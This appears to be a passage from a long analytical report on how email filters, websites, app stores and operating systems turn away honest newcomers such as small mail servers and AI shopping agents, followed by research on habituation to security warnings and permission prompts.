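### Proving who sent a message

Filters can keep a record of senders only if senders can't use one another's names. Three standards deal with this kind of impersonation. Suppose the small travel service from the earlier example runs its own mail server and emails customers their ferry tickets. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), it publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for its domain. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), its server signs each message, and the receiving server checks the signature against a key the service has published. DMARC builds on both by adding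 an instruction for handling messages that fail the checks, as Stanford University IT's *Stanford email authentication* explains. The domain's owner can ask other servers to do nothing, to treat such a message as suspicious or to reject it.

Passing the checks shows that the tickets really came from the travel service's domain, but not that the service is honest. A spammer can register a domain, set up all three standards and pass the same checks that afternoon. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, authentication stops people from using somebody else's name but not from taking a new one, so a new domain that passes every check is still a newcomer.

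A new sender then has to build up a record, and some of that record attaches to the server's IP address as well as to the domain. Alibaba Cloud's *Common bounce email errors and solutions* states that its mail service may reject messages from addresses or domains with low reputations. A small business usually rents its address from a hosting company and can't choose who uses the neighboring addresses or easily find out what the previous user of its own address did.

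Established senders have trouble too. When spammers trick someone at Stanford into giving up a password and send junk from the account, the university's mail servers can end up on a blocklist. According to Stanford University IT, other servers then delay or return legitimate Stanford mail. Hager and Petrlic found that some receiving servers refuse mail even when the sender has set up authentication correctly. Large organizations publish so many records in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, that the replies are too big for some software to handle, and the authentication checks fail. Both problems are nuisances for a large organization, but it has staff who can find the fault and a name that mail providers recognize.

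### Ten clean years

Carlos Fenollosa started running his own mail server at home in 1999. In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (2022), he explains why he gave up. First, other servers refused mail from home internet connections in general, so he rented a server. He had been the only user of its address for the last ten years, and he says that it never sent any spam. He set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, registered with Google's and Microsoft's programs for senders, got a perfect score from a testing site and wrote to blocklist operators. The large providers still didn't deliver his mail, and they often deleted it without telling him or the recipient.

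Fenollosa was not strictly a newcomer, since he had a ten-year record. But one person's mail may provide very little information to a filter that handles enormous volumes, and a record the filter can't detect doesn't help the sender. A spammer with a rented server can send more in an hour than Fenollosa sent in a decade. If a reputation is only visible at high volume, a small sender can be treated as a newcomer indefinitely, which is worse than anything in Friedman and Resnick's game. This is a guess, since providers don't publish how their filters work. Fenollosa himself blamed blocklists that cover whole ranges of addresses, so that one bad sender gets everyone in the range blocked.

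He also accused the large companies of crippling independent mail on purpose, then partly withdrew the charge in a footnote. His account doesn't establish it, because a provider handling millions of spam messages has an innocent reason to discard mail from a suspicious range with as little effort as possible. But the provider also has little reason to find out how much of that mail was honest.

One man's experience can't show how common the problem is, and people whose mail arrives have little reason to write about it. Sean Kamath, who runs two small mail servers for his family, described a milder case in a comment on a 2026 article. Google usually marks his mail as spam and Hotmail tells him he is on a blocklist, but he carries on. The article's author replied that Microsoft does take small senders off its internal list, though applicants sometimes get silence or a stock reply. So the refusals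 aren't always final, and a patient hobbyist can tolerate them, but a travel service whose customers are waiting for their tickets probably can't.

Small companies without their own server can have the same trouble. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* describes OutVoice, a four-person company whose messages went to spam folders, some with phishing warnings attached. The only remedy its founder knew of was a Google form, which he likened to "screaming into the void". The article also cites a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery company, in which 48% of senders said they struggled to stay out of spam folders. Mailgun sells help with that problem, and some of those senders were presumably sending spam, so the figure doesn't measure how often filters turn away honest senders.

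### Rules for large senders, and paying to get in

In 2024 Google and Yahoo introduced published requirements for large senders. Anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts had to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. In April 2025 Microsoft announced similar requirements for large senders to Outlook, and later that year Gmail said it was stepping up enforcement.

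Published conditions are better than guesswork because a sender can find out what is wrong and fix it. A large organization also has the resources to do this work. Staff from several parts of the University of North Carolina helped overhaul its email authentication, according to UNC ITS's *Back story of protecting UNC email reputation* (2024). No major carrier had blocked the university by then, and one of the people responsible considered that a success.

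But meeting the conditions doesn't entitle a sender to delivery, and it is weak evidence that the sender is honest. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found 458,467 popular domains with a DMARC record in July 2026, and a clear jump in adoption after the 2024 rules. Fewer than half of those domains' owners asked other servers to act on every message that failed. The most common record, which 58,064 domains had published word for word, requested no action against those messages. A spammer can copy that record as easily as an honest sender can. The travel service would be far below the 5,000-message threshold, which would exempt it from the strictest conditions, but the exemption wouldn't give it a reputation.

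Senders could also pay for delivery. In 2006 AOL and Yahoo began working with Goodmail, a company that vetted senders and charged them up to a cent per message to bypass the spam filters. This is close to Friedman and Resnick's entry fee. A cent hardly matters to a bank sending a statement, but a spammer who needs to send millions of messages to make a few sales would lose money.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the campaign group MoveOn led a coalition against the scheme. They objected, as Friedman and Resnick had about fees, that charities and small mailing lists might not be able to pay. They also worried about the providers' incentives. A provider that earns money when senders pay to avoid its filters has less reason to stop those filters from losing honest mail, because each lost message gives senders a reason to pay. Goodmail closed in 2011, so nobody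 found out how strong that incentive would have become.

Fenollosa made much the same complaint in 2022. Businesses could get their mail delivered by paying a sending service that the industry trusts, which he called a racket. Yet he said he would happily pay a fee or do some paperwork to prove that his own server was legitimate. He was willing to meet a one-time requirement to earn his own reputation, but objected to paying indefinitely to use someone else's.

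### Where the small servers went

Many owners of small servers have made the same choice as Fenollosa, who moved his domain to a large provider. Berezin used daily records of the top million sites to find where their domains receive mail. In 2016, 44.6% of the domains that accepted mail ran their own server, and by July 2026 22.4% did. Google handled mail for 21.8% and Microsoft for 16.8%, and no other provider he could identify had more than 1.9%.

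The ten-year comparison is a little rough, because the list of popular sites changed in 2022 and some servers that look independent belong to a filtering company. But in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) also found that a few large providers were growing and in-house mail was shrinking. They tracked domains from 2017 to 2021 with a method designed to identify the provider even when server names are misleading.

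Email looks more or less concentrated depending on what one counts. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covered 30 million domains, popular or not, and found that about three quarters used email providers other than Google and Microsoft. Many of these domains belong to small businesses that got email bundled with their website. Seijsener (2025), in *From diversity to dominance*, studied domains in five European countries and found that the top five providers served up to 70.1% of a country's domains, though the largest was always a local company. Toorop, in *Who is “really” running email?*, counted how often mail hosts appeared in queries to a public directory service, which is closer to measuring traffic. Microsoft's Outlook servers ranked first with 14.6%, followed by self-hosted mail with 14.4%.

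Independent mail has shrunk a lot without disappearing, and false refusals are only one possible cause. Owners may also have moved because running a mail server is tedious and the large providers include calendars, storage and good spam filtering in the price. These counts also measure where mail arrives, not how much outgoing mail went missing before an owner decided to move.

A new business can avoid most of the trouble by sending its mail through a provider that already has a reputation, much as the travel service could sell its ferry tickets through a large booking site. It then pays a monthly fee and depends on a company that can change the terms. Each business that does this also leaves fewer independent operators, and Berezin argues that as their number falls, the rest have a harder time getting mail accepted because email systems are tuned to the two largest providers.

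## Which agents, tools and developers are turned away today?

Many AI agents ran into trouble within weeks, whereas small mail servers lost ground over two decades. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and buy things for its user. OpenAI's Dots, xAI's Grok and Instinct do similar tasks. By mid-October, users of all four were reporting that well-known websites blocked their agents.

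Amazon, Yelp, Delta Air Lines, JPMorgan Chase and the brokerage Charles Schwab have refused AI agents, according to an October 17 report in The Verge that Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length. The report also covers users' complaints about Cars.com and the railway Amtrak. Some sites block particular agents by name, and others admit only agents they have approved. Many also run filters against harmful bots, and these filters can stop a customer's agent by accident.

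### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store from Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' credentials and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Meta had already said that it keeps passwords in secure storage without ever exposing them to the model. Both accounts could be true, since a store may object to another company holding its customers' passwords even if the model can't read them.

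EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon has also blocked some of OpenAI's bots by name in its robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all of the site. The file isn't legally binding, and a bot can ignore it.

An agent from a two-person company might stay off this blocklist for months. But Amazon also wants every outside shopping agent to operate openly and respect a site's decision about whether to take part. An agent that gets in because it was overlooked could lose access as soon as it becomes popular.

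The courts haven't settled whether Amazon can require AI agents to get its permission before shopping on its site. In November 2025 it accused Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its user, of computer fraud, and in March 2026 it won a court order against Perplexity's shopping agent. A federal appeals court lifted the order in August, but the main dispute remained unresolved in early November, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article. Perplexity argues that it acts with its users' permission, while Amazon thinks an agent also needs the site's. Even if Perplexity wins, Amazon might still be free to block Comet with software.

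### Approved agents only

Yelp's terms of service, which ConductAtlas archives, set a default-deny rule by forbidding automated access "except as expressly permitted by Yelp". The company told TechCrunch in October that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program. Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI has a license.

Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, suggests that Yelp's rule may be "a price list, not a principle". If so, Yelp is selecting agents by their makers' budgets, and a small maker that can't pay is kept out even if its agent is careful. Friedman and Resnick had the same worry about entry fees. Some news sites also use allowlists. Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and let in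 only approved crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk.

Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan refuses outside agents that try to log in with a customer's banking credentials, but supports customers who share their data through open banking providers. These providers pass on account data with the customer's authorization. Muse gets balances and transactions through one of them, Plaid. Like JPMorgan, Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts.

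Schwab blocks unauthorized logins by AI agents while building its own approved ways for them to connect. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that an MCP server lets the firm control what an outside model can do, and that no model may move money. Financial advisers can use Anthropic's Claude with read-only access to Schwab's data. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Schwab offers advisory firms a $4,800 credit toward Claude's enterprise plans, which have a 20-seat minimum. That minimum can make the approved route hard for a small firm to use, even with the credit.

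Schwab, unusually, counts how often it turns agents away. Wurster gets a daily report, and said that one agent might try to log in 30 to 50 times a week. He concluded that few clients want to use agents this way. He may be right, but the count includes only the agents that Schwab detects, and a client whose agent fails once may not send it again. The count also combines clients' legitimate attempts with attacks.

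It is less clear whether Delta deliberately blocks agents. The Verge reported that the airline was preventing them from booking tickets. According to InternetUA, Delta told TechCrunch only that it had no integration for bookings through outside agents, and didn't confirm that it was deliberately blocking any. A passenger whose agent can't book a ticket has no way to tell whether Delta blocked the agent or just doesn't support such bookings.

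### When a site says yes and the agent still fails

Anti-bot checks on Walmart's website have stopped Meta's agent, Muse, even though Walmart is one of Meta's shopping partners. Walmart said it hadn't built the checks to block Muse.

On November 17, Google published a guide to help websites avoid this problem with Google-Agent, the name its server-based agents use when they browse and act for a user. A website can check that a request carries that name and comes from an address on Google's published list. Google is also experimenting with signing some requests cryptographically. The guide ends with six reasons requests may still fail after a site adds a rule allowing them. The table applies these reasons to the ferry operator from the earlier example.

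| Cause | What could happen at the ferry operator's site |
|---|---|
| Rule priority | A rule against all traffic from data centers takes effect before the rule that admits Google-Agent. |
| Interactive challenges | The firewall admits the agent, but the search form still has a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop programs. |
| Later steps | The rule covers the home page but not the booking system, so the agent can look at ferries but can't book one. |
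| Shared addresses | Many customers' requests arrive from the same few addresses and exceed the limit for each address. |
| Old address list | Google starts using new addresses, and the operator's copy of the list is out of date. |
| Intermediate machines | A machine in front of the web server removes the agent's name or replaces its address. |

Sites limit the requests they accept from each address to stop a single visitor from flooding them. This causes trouble when agents share an address. If a site allows 60 requests a minute from each address and an agent makes 15 while booking, five customers' agents sharing an address would make 75 and exceed the limit, although none of them has done anything unusual.

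Nobody at the ferry company has decided to refuse Google-Agent in any of these cases, and the company may even believe it has let the agent in. To let it in properly, the company has to skip CAPTCHAs for verified requests and relax its address limits. Google-Agent also generally ignores robots.txt (Rijo, 2026, *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent*). A cautious site owner could reasonably hesitate to give up that much control.

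An agent maker less well known than Google has all these problems and more. Some firewall services can already verify Google-Agent, so a site that uses one may only need to change a setting. A newcomer has to persuade the firewall services to recognize its agent, or else persuade websites one at a time. It could publish its own list of addresses, but small companies usually rent servers from a cloud provider, and a rule against data-center traffic will block its agent along with any scrapers (programs that copy data from websites in bulk) hosted there. Fenollosa had a similar problem with his mail server, because the behavior of neighboring servers counted against him. If the company gives up an address, the next customer to rent it could inherit any exceptions websites had made for the agent.

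The site owner also has to find the work worthwhile. Suppose that adding a rule and checking all six causes takes an engineer two hours and costs $200, and that the ferry operator makes $5 on a booking. An agent then has to bring 40 extra bookings to cover the cost. Google's agent might bring that many quickly, but a new agent might never do so. Its maker also can't demonstrate demand while its bookings keep failing.

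### How many sites refuse agents?

The most direct measurement comes from Encore AI, a company that builds agents for businesses. In *If you block an AI agent*, Ginzburg (2026), who runs Encore, reports that the company sent imitations of popular personal assistants to the websites of more than 1,500 organizations in 25 industries. The agents identified themselves, read only public pages and never signed in. About 26% of the sites blocked them.

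That figure probably understates how often real errands fail, since several of the problems Google lists appear only when an agent searches, books or pays. Ginzburg also reports that 94% of the sites couldn't accept an agent connection, though these sites may still let agents use their ordinary pages. Encore benefits when businesses worry about both numbers, but it publishes its checks so that others can recompute the scores.

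Figures for AI crawlers are a poor guide to how many sites turn agents away. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* found that nearly 40% of top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt, but a site owner who doesn't want an AI company to train on the site's articles may still be willing to sell a ticket to an agent. Zyte also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells scraping tools. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, now lets its customers set separate rules for search, agents and training (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). With a single switch for all AI traffic, a site owner who objected only to training could block agents unintentionally.

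### Security, scraping and who keeps the customer

The banks have a strong security argument. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said some agents use a customer's login details and read the screen to move money. An agent with a customer's password can do most of what the customer can, and Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks find it hard to tell such an agent from a person. No US federal law fully settles how the developer, the company deploying the agent and the user should share the loss when something goes wrong, according to 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Barnum warned that customers who hand over their passwords may be liable.

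Other firms have considered the same risk and let agents in. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, but users must approve each trade and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Since May, Robinhood, an American brokerage, has let outside agents trade shares and make card purchases without the customer approving each one. If this causes Robinhood's customers few losses over the next year or two, the stricter firms will find their position harder to defend.

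Some of the evidence about dangerous agents concerns agents used by criminals, not by customers. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a crime campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organizations and take more than 600,000 card records. Banning Muse wouldn't have stopped the campaign, because criminals don't identify their agents when they log in.

Sites also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to the right product may ignore the sponsored ones. Amazon doesn't object to shopping agents as such, since its own Buy for Me feature buys goods from other brands' websites. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) treats the dispute as one over who owns the relationship with the customer. Amazon's security concerns may be sincere,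 but it would have a commercial reason to keep Muse out even if Meta resolved them.

Banks may have a similar motive. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that agents could move people's savings to wherever interest rates are highest. Checking accounts in the United States pay about 0.1% on average, while some online banks and savings platforms pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer who moved $10,000 would gain $320 to $490 a year at the bank's expense. The chief executive of Wells Fargo called the fear greatly exaggerated because customers can already move their money easily online. However, most customers don't do this themselves, and an agent would do it for them.

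Yelp's main concern is scraping. It makes money from its reviews, and an agent can read them and tell the user which restaurant is best without the user visiting Yelp. Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* objects that helping one person use a web page is very different from copying the whole site to train a model. It also warns that if sites may refuse any software between them and a reader, they could end up refusing the tools that read pages aloud to people with impaired vision.

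Meta replies that when a site turns away a personal agent, it also turns away the customer using it. Meta has signed up retailers including Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. It is also working with Sierra, an AI customer service company, to develop Poppy, a standard that would let an agent tell a business whom it is acting for. Unlike Meta, the maker of a new agent probably can't get meetings with large retailers.

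Ginzburg adds that the sites won't notice what they are losing. A frustrated customer may phone to complain, but an agent that fails on one site books somewhere else and may avoid the first site next time. There is some evidence of such losses from news sites. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared changes in traffic at publishers that blocked AI bots with changes at those that didn't, and found that large publishers lost traffic by blocking. Shopping agents may not affect stores the way chatbots affect newspapers, but a store that blocks agents shouldn't assume that all of those customers will visit the site themselves.

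### Getting a tool listed

The easiest place for developers to list an MCP server is the official MCP Registry, which the protocol's maintainers opened as a preview in September 2025. Developers submit a short description of the server, including where to download it or connect to it, and prove they control its name by logging in to GitHub or verifying a web domain. The registry stores the description but not the code. Its maintainers leave security scanning to others and remove malicious entries when they learn of them, so the registry works more like a blocklist than an allowlist. The developer of the fake Postmark server could have listed it there under a personal account, though not under Postmark's domain.

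AI companies are choosier about the directories inside their own products. Anthropic's 2025 policy for its Claude directory required a privacy policy, a support contact, a test account with sample data and at least three working examples. Developers also had to label which tools only read data and which could change or delete it. OpenAI, which began accepting apps for ChatGPT's directory in December 2025, requires developers to verify their identity. The small travel service could do most of this in a few days. But Anthropic's policy also barred servers that carry out financial transactions for users, so even if the service was honest, it could have offered ferry searches but not taken payment.

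In December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, and just over 75 connectors in Claude's directory, less than 1% of that total. The official open registry had nearly 2,000 entries at about that time, or roughly a fifth. These figures are a year old, and an unlisted server hasn't necessarily been refused. Many were probably experiments whose makers never applied. Users can also often connect an unlisted server by entering its address, unless their employer's settings prevent it.

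Nobody seems to have measured how many legitimate servers the directories have refused, and the companies don't publish rejected applications. An estimate from one large directory would be more useful than another count of malicious skills.

### Android apps and their authors' names

Android has long let people install apps from outside Google's store. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android devices, which include most Android phones outside China, would block apps from developers who hadn't verified their identity, even apps from another store or a website. It scheduled the change for September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and for other countries from 2027. For full distribution, a developer must give Google a legal name and contact details, pay $25 and register each app, and may also have to show government identification.

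Google compared the rule to an identity check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. The rule is meant to stop someone who distributes malware from returning the next day under a new name. Friedman and Resnick recommended something similar, a permanent identifier. Google said it had found more than 50 times as much malware from sideloaded internet sources as on its own store. That's a good reason to worry about those sources, but it doesn't measure how many honest developers the rule would exclude.

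F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalog of free and open-source apps, warned in September 2025 that the rule would end the project as it existed. F-Droid builds apps from their published source code and signs many of them itself. It argued that it can't force the apps' authors to register with Google, and that registering the apps itself would mean taking over identifiers that belong to the authors. It also said that an identity check is a poor substitute for source code that anyone can inspect, and that malware had often reached Google's store. Some authors may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those who write software for dissidents.

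Google then made two main concessions. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without showing government identification, but they can share their apps with only 20 devices. Experienced users can install unverified apps, but first they have to turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait a day. The delay is meant to counter scams in which a caller pressures the victim into installing something at once.

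These concessions help people who already know what they want. They do less for a developer seeking new users, because someone curious about an app probably won't wait a day to try it. F-Droid could survive with its present users and still find it much harder to attract others. It's too early to tell how many developers will register, and those who give up may not say why.

### Signed programs that Windows doesn't know

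Windows lets people run programs from unknown developers but usually warns them first. Its SmartScreen feature checks the reputation of a downloaded file and of the certificate the developer used to sign it. If neither has a record, Windows shows the message "Windows protected your PC" and hides the button for running the program behind a "More info" link. As with email, a valid signature alone doesn't establish a reputation.

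Developers could once avoid the wait by buying a more expensive certificate, which required a stricter identity check and gave their programs a good reputation immediately. Microsoft ended that advantage in 2024. New developers now have to build a reputation through downloads, and Microsoft doesn't publish how many they need. A popular game may get enough in days, but a program for a few dozen beekeepers may never have enough users. Certificates also expire sooner, because industry rules have limited new ones to 460 days since March 2026. Some developers have found that the warnings return after they renew.

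Smart App Control, an optional feature of Windows 11, is stricter than SmartScreen. If Microsoft's service can't predict whether a program is safe and the program has no valid signature, Windows blocks it, and the user can't make an exception for that one program. SmartScreen lets the user continue, so an honest developer has to tell new customers to ignore the warning and click "Run anyway", the same advice a malware distributor would give.

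## What did phones, browsers and desktops show about permission prompts?

Someone who has clicked "Run anyway" for a dozen safe programs may do the same for a harmful one without reading the message. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, and it doesn't require a decision to stop paying attention. When a warning looks like one a person remembers, the brain relies on the memory and takes in less of what is on the screen, even if the new warning concerns something far more dangerous.

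### How quickly attention fades

People start to tune out warnings almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015) and found that activity in the visual processing centers dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning, then dropped further after that. Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned 25 people for *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016) and found that warnings hold attention better when their appearance changes.

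A single scanner session can't show whether attention to warnings recovers overnight, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 80 pictures of ordinary warnings, 80 of warnings that kept changing (with a symbol, a red background or an animation) and 100 of everyday software. Some of the software pictures were new each day, so the researchers could tell habituation from tiredness. The average number of points people's eyes rested on per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. Attention recovered a little overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

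The same team then ran a more realistic experiment, since nobody normally sees 160 warnings in 15 minutes. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download and rank three apps each weekday from a store the researchers had built. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The students had to refuse any app whose permissions would let it charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They first passed a quiz on these four permissions, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

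At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings changed refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each ordinary warning a student had already seen cut the odds of refusing the next risky app by about 2.7%. Over the roughly 71 warnings the average student saw, that compounds to a fall in the refusal rate from 87% to roughly 50%.

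Most of the decline seems to have come from students paying less attention to the warnings. Changing a warning's appearance, for example with a new background color, prevented about two thirds of the decline, even though it gave students no information about how dangerous an app was. Some of the decline may have been sensible learning, since students who installed a risky app suffered no harm and so had some reason to conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

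In the severe example from the earlier model of when to admit strangers, asking a reviewer was better than refusing everyone only if the reviewer caught more than about 81% of attackers. Asking is worth +0.29 per request if the reviewer catches 87%, −0.26 at 76%, and −1.31 at 55%. So a permission prompt could help in its first week and do harm by its third, even if the software and the rule stay the same. Real reviewers might do even worse than the students in the experiment, who got regular practice at refusing because more than a third of their warnings were risky.

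### Permissions on phones

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions once, on the last screen before installation. Users had to accept them all or not install the app. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in the laboratory, ten knew about the list but didn't look at it, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed such a list, so these users had seen many of them.

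Few people understood the list even when asked to study it. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. One permission, listed under the heading "Services that cost you money", let an app make phone calls. Almost as many people thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card (32%) as knew that it allowed calls (35%). An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half the answers were at least partly right.

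The list was useful to some people. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe abandoning an app because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read.

An install screen also makes users decide too early, before they have seen what the app does. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent modified phones to 36 people for a week and recorded 27 million requests for permission-protected resources. In 75% of cases the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. The researchers later showed participants screenshots taken when an app had used a sensitive permission. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests, most often because the request seemed unrelated to the app's purpose.

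Asking every time was impractical because apps used the most sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour. Asking only the first time would have produced a bearable number of prompts, about 34 in the week, but a person's first answer predicted the next one poorly. When participants judged the same app and the same permission twice, their answers agreed only 51% of the time. That is no better than chance, since two unrelated answers would agree about 55% of the time if people block 35% of requests. Agreement rose to 84% when the app was visible on both occasions or hidden on both. People seemed to be judging the situation as well as the app, and software that remembers only the app and the permission can't take the situation into account.

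Android 6, released in 2015, moved sensitive permissions to runtime prompts, which appear when an app first needs something. Users could now refuse one permission and keep the app, and the task they were doing often made the reason for the request clear. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded about 36,000 permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions over 30 days each. People refused 16.7% of the requests. The refusal rate ranged from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong across countries and regions, and from 12% for stored files to 30% for the microphone across permissions.

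There are signs that people thought about their answers, though we can't tell from a refusal rate whether they refused the right requests. They refused 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had. When they approved a request, the most common reason they gave was that they wanted a feature that needed the permission. They seldom said they just wanted the prompt to go away, though people may not like to admit that.

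Explanations also had a large effect. People refused 7.1% of requests when the app explained why it was asking and 15.4% when it didn't, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of permission and for differences between people and apps. But Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which many of the stated purposes were wrong. An attacker can write a plausible reason as easily as an honest developer can, so explanations may reduce false refusals but also increase false admissions.

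### Twenty-five million browser warnings

The best evidence that people don't always click through warnings comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied how Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share their data responded to more than 25 million warnings. The table shows how often people continued to the site despite each kind of warning.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
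|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of these six warnings. In earlier laboratory studies, however, 55% to 80% of participants ignored certificate warnings similar to the one in Firefox. In one of those studies, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Some of the pessimism about users therefore came from how researchers had tested them.

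False alarms probably explain much of the difference between the rows. The malware and phishing warnings relied on a Google list of dangerous sites that was almost always right. A certificate warning means the browser can't confirm a site's identity. The cause may be an attacker intercepting the connection or a mistake in the site's setup, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two. One earlier study found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning. People who ignore such a warning are often right to do so.

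How often people see a warning also matters, but it can't explain the whole difference. Over about a month, Chrome installations that showed a given type of warning at least once averaged 3.7 warnings for certificates, 2.8 for malware and 1.9 for phishing. Those averages are fairly close, while the share of people who went ahead ranged from 18% to 70%.

The effect of repetition is easier to see when comparing certificate warnings with each other. Chrome users clicked through the most common one, for an untrusted issuer, 81.8% of the time, and half of those who did so took less than about 1.7 seconds. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates 57.4% of the time and took about a second longer.

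Some of the gap between the two browsers came from how the rates were counted. Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and ignores one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, they see ten and ignore nine, a rate of 90%. Chrome also didn't let people past certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this restriction could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

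Technical skill didn't seem to make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users ignored Firefox's phishing warnings 34.8% of the time and Windows users 8.9%, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Skilled users may trust their own judgment more, which is a little worrying because many people who supervise coding agents are programmers.

### A warning that worked without being understood

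Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They replaced the technical language with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, such as passwords or credit card numbers. The button for going back to safety was bright blue, while the link for continuing was plain gray text that appeared only after users clicked "Advanced".

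After the release, the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. But survey respondents understood the new text little better than the old text or the warnings in other browsers. The team had wanted to help people make an informed choice, but the new design mostly steered them. Steering is useful when the safe choice is obvious, but a designer could use the same techniques, such as button color, to get more approvals.

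Some heeded warnings turn people away from honest sites. Suppose the small travel service from the earlier examples, the ferry company's honest partner, forgets to renew its certificate. If its visitors behave like the average Chrome user, about 62% of them will leave. The figures will count them all as people who heeded a warning, but for the service these are false refusals. They do give the service a strong reason to renew the certificate, and its owner can discover the warning more easily than a firewall's silent refusal.

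Researchers disagree somewhat about whether extra clicks help. Akhawe and Felt doubted it, because more people clicked through Chrome's malware warning, which took two clicks, than Firefox's, which took one. They suggested that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. According to the 2015 paper on Chrome's redesign, however, such hurdles had raised the share of people heeding warnings by 2 to 15 percentage points. An extra click may stop a few undecided people, but it won't do much to stop those who dismiss warnings out of habit.

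### Saying no to notifications

People turn down most requests from websites to send notifications, which can appear even when the site isn't open. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues report in *Shhh...be quiet!* (2021) that these requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. People granted 12% of them on desktop computers and 23% on Android.

This counts against any theory that people approve whatever they see. People lose almost nothing by refusing a notification request, since they can still read the article or use the shop. Many also don't want notifications. BetaNews' *Google is cutting off noisy websites in Chrome* cites Chrome data showing that users interact with fewer than 1% of the notifications they receive, so even many of the approvals must have been worth little.

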